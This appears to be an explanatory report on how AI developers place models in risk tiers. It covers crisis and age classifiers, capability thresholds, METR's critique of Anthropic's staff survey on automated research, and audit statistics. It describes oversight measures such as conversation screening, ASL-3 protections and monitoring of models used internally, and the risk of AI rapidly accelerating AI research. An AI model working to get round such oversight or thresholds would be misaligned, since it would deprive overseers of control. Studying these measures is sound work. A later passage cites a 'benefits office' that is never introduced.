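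In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows the user where to find help. Anthropic also published scores for how well its models responded to people at risk, but those scores don't measure how many such people the classifier missed or how many users it flagged by mistake.

The base-rate problem is milder here but still serious. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a screen with the earlier error rates would be right about 12% of the users it flags. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number, since the other 88% lose only a moment, but not nearly accurate enough for calling the police to someone's home.

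### Declared age and predicted age

Age is simpler to establish than suicidal intent, because every user has a true age that somebody could in principle check. Declared ages show how unreliable users' statements about themselves can be when they have a reason to lie. In a 2022 survey for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were registered as 18 or over.

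Developers have therefore begun to predict age as well as ask for it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18, using signals such as the stated age, the account's age and the times of day it was used. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers, which an adult can remove by proving their age, for instance with a selfie. This default treats some adults as teenagers in order to miss fewer children. The announcement gave no error rates, so the number of mistakes of either kind is unclear.

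Better figures exist for software that estimates age from a photograph. In a 2024 evaluation, the US standards agency NIST found that the best program's estimates on a large set of visa photographs were off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

An average error of three years makes an age limit of 18 hard to enforce, even though it is impressive for guessing a stranger's age. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would estimate that about 40% of 17-year-olds were 18 or older. Shop cashiers also misjudge ages, so shops commonly ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof. Under that rule, only about 2% of 17-year-olds would pass on looks alone, but about 78% of 22-year-olds would have to show a document.

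### Privacy, unequal access and stigma

Sorting users by risk requires the developer to know more about them. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and individual security researchers must show a passport or similar document. A crisis classifier has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few people at risk. Anthropic's main response to the privacy concern is a planned system that will run automated checks on data kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Meanwhile, some organisations with existing exemptions can opt out of data retention. These options may satisfy a bank, but neither is available to an independent researcher with a personal subscription.

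A good biologist who is between jobs, or at a small university outside the United States, is at a disadvantage under these access rules and may find it hard to get access. Both companies limit individuals to their lowest cybersecurity tier, and OpenAI's biology terms are for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for its life sciences models since September, but its separate plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States.

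OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but defends a conservative approach to research that could also do harm. Anthropic has reduced this friction somewhat in cybersecurity. It accepts open-source maintainers and independent bug hunters, gives organisations that qualify for a lower tier access at that level while considering them for a higher one, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Biology could use a similar route, perhaps with an established laboratory supervising an outsider's work. It would still have to guard against insiders, since the scientists Anthropic blocked show that professional standing is an imperfect test.

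Stigma is harder to undo than a refusal. A person who learns that software has labelled them suicidal or dangerous may stop confiding in anyone, and the label could do real damage if an employer or insurer saw it. OpenAI's measures in October 2025 mostly acted on the conversation, by pointing people to crisis lines, switching sensitive exchanges to safer models and suggesting breaks in long sessions. This approach is sensible as far as it goes, because a helpline message can appear without anyone adding a permanent label to an account. A developer that does keep a label should set an expiry date and let the user contest the label. Someone who talked about suicide in March may be well by June, and may never have been at risk if the screen's flags are right 12% of the time.

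## Using staff judgement to place a model in a tier

Vetting security testers and biologists makes sense only if somebody has already decided that the model they want is too dangerous to give to everyone. The developer makes that decision under a safety framework it wrote itself. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels. The three work in roughly the same way. The developer sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, and checks each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the developer applies stronger safeguards that it chose in advance.

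### Thresholds in words, and tests that run out

Most thresholds are descriptions without numbers. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology, which is that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the threshold for automated research as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. No test measures "meaningfully" or "dramatically", so the developer has to test something easier and argue from the result about whether the model meets the threshold.

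Anthropic compared its model with an entry-level researcher. A model that can't do a beginner's job can't replace a whole team of excellent researchers, so a clear failure shows that the model is well below the threshold. A pass is much harder to interpret, because a model can do well on exercises with clear success criteria and still be very bad at a vague project that takes a week.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was getting the highest possible score, or close to it, on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On a second set, built from scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher only if the model had scored below 0.6, a threshold that the designer of the tests had set by personal judgement. The model still had room to improve on a set of 45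 hard software problems, of which it solved about 21 on average. But Anthropic admitted in the model's documentation, quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), that most of the automated tests could no longer help to rule anything out, which left it to ask its staff.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and its scaffolding (the software that feeds a model its tasks and lets it act). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it was.

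The staff's reasons were that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and had too little information about the organisation to judge what mattered most. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may come from differences between jobs, because Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as researchers.

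Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", without giving a number. It also wrote that its staff had no consensus on how likely such harm was, and that the damage could be several times greater than from any other danger it had assessed. Given that potential damage, even a 5% chance that the model had crossed the threshold might be too high, and the survey could not detect a chance that small.

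### What METR found wrong with the survey

The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's reasoning that spring in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

The most serious fault was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. Under the cut-off rule for tiers, knowing just that a probability is below 50% justifies the low tier only if missing a dangerous model is no worse than over-classifying a safe one, which probably nobody at Anthropic believes.

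The wording may also have steered respondents. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next of its AI Safety Levels, and told respondents at the top that their answers were one of its main inputs in deciding whether to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table headed as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read the heading knew which answer Anthropic expected. METR rated the wording a minor issue, and it is hard to say how much it mattered.

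Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly, and later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

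METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even if every conversation was scrupulous, it was a problem that Anthropic followed up only the five worrying answers. If any of the other 11 people had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-ups could only reduce the number of people who thought the model was close. Five out of 16 is also a large minority. If the 16 had been a random sample of the technical staff, the share who would have given a higher first answer could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 59%.

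METR also disputed the argument around the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for every other dangerous field. METR thinks this is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. A model also doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the overall direction.

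METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating research in any field that mattered. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The outside evidence is somewhat reassuring about Opus 4.6 but less so about the method, because a developer choosing safeguards before a release can't wait for months of public use.

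METR's recommended changes would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage. It could survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and report what access each person had to the model and for how long. METR also suggests tracking figures that don't depend on opinion, such as spending on AI research and the computing power required for a given result.

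### Access, a veto and two versions

METR could find these faults because Anthropic showed it unpublished material, including the survey questions, an account of the follow-ups, some results from monitoring for faster progress, and an internal review of the risk report. A reader of the public report would not have known that the lowest box went up to 50%.

In return, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was a pilot, veto its publication, but it did neither. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Even an unused veto might make a reviewer more cautious, and outsiders can't tell whether this one did.

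Anthropic's response to the criticism is known mainly from the corrections METR expected it to make. METR wrote one review of the risk report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make clear that one person had never directly answered, and would describe the imagined scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review, which treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. Both corrections make the description of the survey more accurate, but readers still can't tell from them how far below 50% the other 15 people put the chance.

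### Why METR distrusts such answers

METR's own research on how well people judge AI's effect on their work gave it another reason for doubt.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and according to METR they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 minutes with it, but a typical developer would have guessed about 80.

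These people were skilled, had just finished the work they were judging, and had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. They may have noticed the typing time the model saved but overlooked the time they spent waiting for it and correcting its mistakes.

The 19% figure applies only to the AI tools of early 2025. METR tried to update it with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero.

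METR regards even those figures as unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they were holding back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people more selective too.

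Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI saves 22 of the 100 hours, but if the developer withholds the two tasks where it helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks that its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it can't say by how much.

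Because its experiment had run into problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because someone may use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, even if the dashboard is of little use. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question.

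METR doubts even the lower figures. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, which could mean that they were better calibrated or that they had given one result too much weight. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

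Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial involved different people, and the survey asked about value instead of time, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But an organisation that had only the survey would have had no reason to suspect a slowdown.

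The developers in the trial thought AI was more useful than it was, and staff with the same bias would have been too quick to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague. But the biosecurity experts who forecast AI's test scores expected progress to come later than it did, and Anthropic was also asking for a forecast, because its question was about a model with tools that nobody had built yet. Staff with the forecasters' bias would have underestimated the model. The two biases could cancel out, or either could dominate. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

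For future surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity as well as the individuals concerned. Managers see what a team delivers, but they may have approved the spending on AI, which could bias their answers.

### How Anthropic judged later models

According to METR, Anthropic's surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while its survey on Claude Mythos, the next big step, had 130. A larger sample makes the average more stable but doesn't remove an error that most respondents share.

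Anthropic also changed what it was looking for. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the version of its policy in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. The first condition is close to measurable, but the second still needs judgement because a hiring spree or a lucky discovery could produce the same speedup.

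In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models hadn't reached this line and invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

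The main public evidence is a set of test scores for every model Anthropic has built, including three that it hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

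Employees using the most capable internal model gave a much larger number, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. Suppose staff work took 55% of the time needed for an advance, and waiting for experiments to run took the other 45%. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the advance takes 45% plus about 5%, or half as long as before. The employees may also be exaggerating, as participants did in the 2025 trial. METR, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found their reports "challenging to interpret" and gave more weight to other evidence.

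The public can't see most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the material METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have a better-informed judgement than they had in February, and it comes from people who don't work for Anthropic, but they still have to take much of it on trust.

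Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks the public version shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic was slightly more cautious in its stock market filing, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In February, it had described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate research in key fields. Both of Anthropic's statements may have been right at the time, which is a good reason for any judgement of this kind to expire after a few months.

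Records of work can be used to check what staff say. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line is as good as it used to be. That is a big assumption, since models can write verbose code, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. Anthropic has also built an index from its internal documents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The February figure fits what the 16 employees said about Opus 4.6 at the time.

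Anthropic could use the index for seed questions by asking its staff each quarter to predict the next figure. Nobody can yet tell from Anthropic's published surveys whether the employees most enthusiastic about the model are the best forecasters or the worst.

### When a developer can't rule the danger out

Developers have also done the opposite when tests were exhausted, moving a model up a tier because they could not show that it belonged in the lower one.

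Anthropic used staff judgement to place Claude Opus 4 in a tier in May 2025. The threshold concerned helping people with a basic technical background with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed it, but could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model under its third safety level, ASL-3. According to Anthropic, that level includes software that screens conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around it, and controls against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, stayed at the second level, with far fewer protections.

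OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks. It treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. ChatGPT Agent got four out of ten questions right on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3 model, but the two did about equally well on some other tests.

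Transformer reports that the experts OpenAI consulted saw "substantial potential" for the system to improve users' capabilities, perhaps compressing days of research into minutes. But they thought this applied particularly to people who already had laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold is about novices. The experts had good grounds for concern, but on a slightly different question from the one that decided the tier. The laboratory trial that began that summer found no clear benefit to novices from the models of the time, so OpenAI may have placed the product in too high a tier. Even if it did, the decision wasn't a mistake, because OpenAI didn't have the trial's result when it decided and the harm it feared was very large.

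In both of these cases, doubt put the model in a higher tier. But Opus 4.6 had passed the score below which Anthropic could rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, and staff opinion still helped to keep it below the research threshold. The difference is defensible because an entry-level researcher is a deliberately low bar for a threshold about whole teams of top researchers, so a model could clear the bar and still be far from the danger. The work involved may have mattered too. Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready in May 2025, and most customers would hardly notice them. Securing a company against the best-equipped thieves in the world, and monitoring everything its own models do inside it, is much more work.

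Underestimating a dangerous model's risk is usually much worse than overestimating a safe one's, so a developer should require stronger evidence from staff to keep a model in a low tier than to move it up. A reasonable rule would let a few credible dissenters move a model up, but require staff to give probabilities well below the cut-off before the developer moves it down or leaves it where it is. Under that rule, the first answers from five of the 16 respondents would at least have delayed the decision until Anthropic had asked everyone again with better answer options.

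Google DeepMind's published verdicts can be very brief. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and marks both "CCL not reached". Like the lowest box in Anthropic's survey, that entry would look the same whether the people who decided thought the chance that the model had reached the threshold was 1% or 45%.

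## Testing whether the tiers predict harm

Outsiders cannot check a verdict such as "CCL not reached". A developer that wants people to trust its tiers can test them in four ways, each harder and more informative than the last. It can test whether two assessors give the same case the same tier, whether one assessor gives the same answer months later, whether assessors are right about cases with known answers, and whether high-tier deployments do more harm than low-tier ones. Tiers can pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth, which is the only one that measures whether they predict harm.

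### Agreement between two assessors

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) rates the security of AI projects from public files. An assessor looks for particular controls, such as limits on how fast users can send requests, and scores each from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). To test how much the scores depend on the assessor, a second person independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects. Of the 30 pairs of scores, 18 matched exactly (60%) and 29 were within one level of each other (96.7%).

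Chance alone would produce some of those matches. The first assessor gave 13 zeros, seven ones, nine twos and one three, and the second gave nearly the same mix. If they had handed out those scores at random, they would have matched 32% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the assessors filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

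In this case it is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41. This version counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 the same as one between 0 and 1. Weighted versions give larger gaps a larger penalty and compare the average penalty with the average expected by chance.

| Penalty for a disagreement | Average penalty | Average by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Number of levels apart | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
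| Number of levels apart, squared | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

Agreement on the same 30 pairs can therefore look mediocre or rather good depending on the penalty, so the organiser should choose the penalty before seeing the scores and base it on the consequences of a disagreement. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor thought a control was missing and the other thought it was present. Under the framework's rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores zero, so a gap between 0 and 1 can matter more than one between 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues think such small differences are unlikely to change many results. They also keep the lower score when the evidence is ambiguous, which is the more cautious choice.

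The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the kappa. The assessors differed mostly where a document described a practice, such as scanning for security holes, but no file showed the project enforcing it. A clearer rule about what counts as evidence would probably fix that. With only thirty scores, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%.

With more than two assessors, the organiser should check agreement for each pair separately. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters classified 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act, and the kappas between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83.

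Two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.83 in several categories, while a third agreed with them at only 0.46 to 0.66. The first two may have been right or may have shared a misreading, and kappa would be the same either way.

Shared mistakes are common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 security staff what one part of a standard rating system covers (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). The answer is clear in the documentation, but only 74 people chose it, while 112 chose the same wrong answer. Two of these people picked at random would be more than twice as likely to agree on the wrong answer as on the right one. Assessors of AI deployments often share their training and read the same supplier's documents, so their errors are likely to overlap too, and two assessors would agree perfectly even if both put every deployment in the low tier.

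### The same assessor nine months later

Wunder and colleagues studied the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10 and sorts them into five levels, from none to critical. Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again, mixed in with two new ones, and 68% of them gave at least one of the repeated weaknesses a different severity level.

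Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, with 27 going up and 24 going down. These changes look more like noise than the result of anything people learned in those nine months, because learning would probably have moved most of them in the same direction.

The form was partly at fault. One question on it is whether an attack affects anything beyond the weak component itself. For each of the five weaknesses the researchers examined, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Rewriting this question would help more than retraining the assessors.

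A company can check with little effort whether an assessor's answers are stable by slipping ten of the assessor's old cases, with the names changed, into the next batch. But stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, because an assessor who overlooked leaks of private data in March will probably overlook them again in December.

### Cases with known answers

Wunder and colleagues could also measure accuracy, because the official documentation gives the correct answer for some ratings. Neither years of experience with the system nor self-rated knowledge of its documents predicted accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, as did those who answered more factual questions about it correctly, but the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation, so putting the relevant definition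 next to each question would be an easy improvement.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) provides written scenarios with known tiers under the AI Act, for testing software that classifies AI systems. In one test, the software found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It was worse at separating the two lowest tiers, which the Act doesn't define clearly. A company could give the same scenarios to its project managers. This would measure whether people who felt confident were right, which the study by Schnitzer and colleagues didn't do.

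Known-answer cases, like seed questions, are useful only if they resemble the real ones. A right answer here also means one that matches the law, and a system in the correct legal tier can still do a lot of damage. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, use the term criterion validity for whether a test's results correlate with an established standard. For a risk tier, the standard that matters is later harm. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the AI Act already uses benchmark scores to classify some models, and warn that a benchmark that doesn't measure what matters for safety could make unsafe systems look safe and lead to needless restrictions on safe ones.

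### An audit of both tiers

Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, with 100 in the high tier and 900 in the low tier. Auditors count a deployment as harmful if it would do serious harm without extra safeguards. They check all 100 in the high tier and find 40 harmful. They also check 90 chosen at random from the low tier and find three harmful.

| | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 900 |
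| Checked | 100 | 90 |
| Found harmful | 40 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful in the whole tier | 40 | 30 |

Three in 90 is 3.3%, which implies about 30 harmful deployments among the 900. The company therefore has about 70 harmful deployments in total, and its tiers flagged 40 of them, or about 57%.

If the auditors had checked only the high tier, they would have found 60 over-classified cases and no missed ones. Management might reasonably have decided that the tier was too strict and made it smaller, which would have increased the number of missed cases. Companies have reason to audit this way, because they expect the danger to be in the high tier and already have the paperwork for it.

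The figure of 57% is very uncertain because it depends on only three cases. The true rate of harm in the low tier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9.4%, or between about 6 and 85 harmful deployments. The tiers may therefore have caught anywhere from 32% to 87% of the harmful deployments. Checking 300 low-tier cases and finding ten harmful ones would narrow that range to between about 43% and 74%.

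Even with 30 missed cases, these tiers are worth having. If missing a harmful deployment is nine times as bad as over-classifying a harmless one, the company's weighted errors total 330 (30 × 9 for the missed cases plus 60 for the over-classified ones). The total would be 630 if every deployment were put in the low tier and 930 if every deployment were put in the high tier.

The auditors need to check both tiers equally thoroughly, preferably without knowing which tier a case came from. A reviewer who expects low-tier cases to be harmless may spend ten minutes on each and miss half the harm. The real number in the low tier would then be about 60, and only 40% of the harm would have been in the high tier.

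### Recalls, exploited weaknesses and AI incidents

Medical devices are a real example of the same pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them by risk. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, generally need a clinical trial before approval, while moderate-risk devices usually must show only that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that came to market between 2008 and 2017.

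| | Stricter pathway | Lighter pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious kind | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Estimated chance of such a recall within nine years | 5.8% | 0.9% |

Devices from the stricter pathway had 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls (plausible range 4.4 to 12.1), after adjusting for time on the market, so the FDA's classes did predict these recalls. But 216 of the 232 devices with such recalls, or 93%, came through the lighter pathway, because it handled 91 times as many devices.

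Many earlier studies looked only at recalled devices and concluded that the lighter pathway was more dangerous. Dubin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they also counted devices that were never recalled. Anyone who studies AI incidents without knowing how many deployments each tier contains can make the same mistake as the earlier studies.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because regulators and manufacturers watch high-risk devices more closely, so they may find more of the faults. A correct tier also gives no protection if the organisation doesn't apply the safeguards that go with it, and devices didn't always go through the pathway that matched their risk class. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA considered 342 submissions for devices in the highest class through the lighter pathway, and cleared 228.

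Software security has better outcome data, because researchers can see which weaknesses attackers later exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found that the weaknesses rated "high" or "critical" under CVSS included 82.1% of those exploited. But those two levels contain 58.1% of all weaknesses, so picking the same number at random would have caught about 58% of the exploited ones. A statistical model trained on records of past attacks caught 82% by flagging only 7.3% of all weaknesses.

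The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, because its publisher says that it measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also notes that high severity does not guarantee a high likelihood of exploitation. But 56% of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed still used CVSS in assessing risk. The statistical model also needed a long record of attacks, and AI deployments mostly lack one, which is a good reason to start keeping it.

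Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of AI risk tiers. The closest study is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' stock market filings to investors. In 45% of cases the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and in 50% it didn't disclose the risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

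Those filings are about risks to investors, so they are a poor substitute for tiers. The test is also easy to pass, because a company that listed all 24 types of risk would get a perfect score, much as a company that put every deployment in the high tier would never miss a high-risk one. Still, the gap between system failures and social harms suggests that companies pay most attention to harms that cost them money, and a company's own tiers may well have the same bias.

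### Safeguards that hide the danger

Suppose about 4% of low-tier deployments do serious harm, and 40% of high-tier deployments would do so without extra safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the high-tier cases, the high-tier rate also falls to 4%. Someone comparing the two rates might conclude that the tiers are worthless and the safeguards unnecessary, even though both worked.

This is another reason to estimate the risk both with and without the high tier's safeguards. The company can compare the estimate with safeguards to what happens. It can check the estimate without safeguards, at least roughly, by running the system with them off on old or simulated cases where nobody can get hurt.

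Comparing cases near the boundary is another way to separate the two effects. Suppose assessors score deployments from 0 to 100 and the high tier starts at 50. Deployments that scored 49 and 50 should be about equally dangerous, but only those that scored 50 get the safeguards. If 20 of the 200 deployments just below the line cause harm (10%), compared with two of the 200 just above it (1%), the safeguards seem to prevent about 90% of the harm. The high tier's observed harm rate of 4% would then have been about 40% without them.

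This calculation assumes that the safeguards work as well on the most dangerous deployments as on borderline ones. It also depends on just two cases above the line, so the true reduction could plausibly be as low as about 65%, which would imply about 11% instead of 40%. Few companies have 400 deployments near a boundary, so a regulator that can pool cases from many companies is better placed to use this method.

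Project teams can also bias the comparison by lowering risky systems' scores to 49. The group just below the boundary would then be more dangerous than its scores suggest, making the safeguards look more effective than they are. An unusually large number of scores just below the boundary is a sign that this has happened.

Closer monitoring distorts the comparison in the other direction, as it may have done for medical devices. If a company reads every complaint about its high-tier systems and hardly any about the rest, the high tier will look worse than it is. Monitoring a random sample from each tier equally closely for a few months would remove most of this bias.

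### Harm too rare to count

As a rule of thumb, a clean record of *n* cases rules out only harm rates above about 3/*n*. If each case independently has a probability *p* of harm, the probability of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the auditors had found nothing wrong in their 90 low-tier cases, they could have ruled out only rates above 3.3%, and the low tier could still have contained 30 harmful deployments.

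Even that bound is too optimistic if the cases aren't independent. Ninety deployments that run on one supplier's model may all work well until a single update breaks them all.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. For the benefits office, a near miss is a wrong refusal that the caseworker catches before it goes out. The office also runs a simple simulated test by planting errors in drafts. This will soon show whether the caseworker's check catches 60% of errors or 30%, even if there are no evictions to count.

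Near-miss reports and simulated tests are both imperfect substitutes. A rise in reported near misses might mean that the system has got worse or that staff have got better at reporting. The office should therefore check, where it can, whether near misses track actual harm, for instance by seeing whether the teams that catch the most errors also send out the most wrong refusals. Simulated tests can show only the kinds of failure that their designers thought to include.

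Waiting for incident databases to supply the missing evidence is a poor plan. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the recorded incidents. Most of the records came from clusters of news reports, and journalists are unlikely to notice a benefits claimant who gives up after being wrongly refused.

### Estimates that cost money

Assessors' answers can change once a tier has consequences. The best evidence comes from German banks. Under rules introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to set how much capital they had to hold against a loan. A lower estimate let them hold less. The banks applied the rules to one group of loans at a time, so two banks might estimate the same firm's risk in the same year, with the estimate affecting capital requirements at only one of them.

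Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The bias was largest where a bank had most to gain. The interest rates banks charged predicted defaults better than their official estimates, which suggests that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported. If the rules had used actual default rates, these banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans, an increase of 76%.

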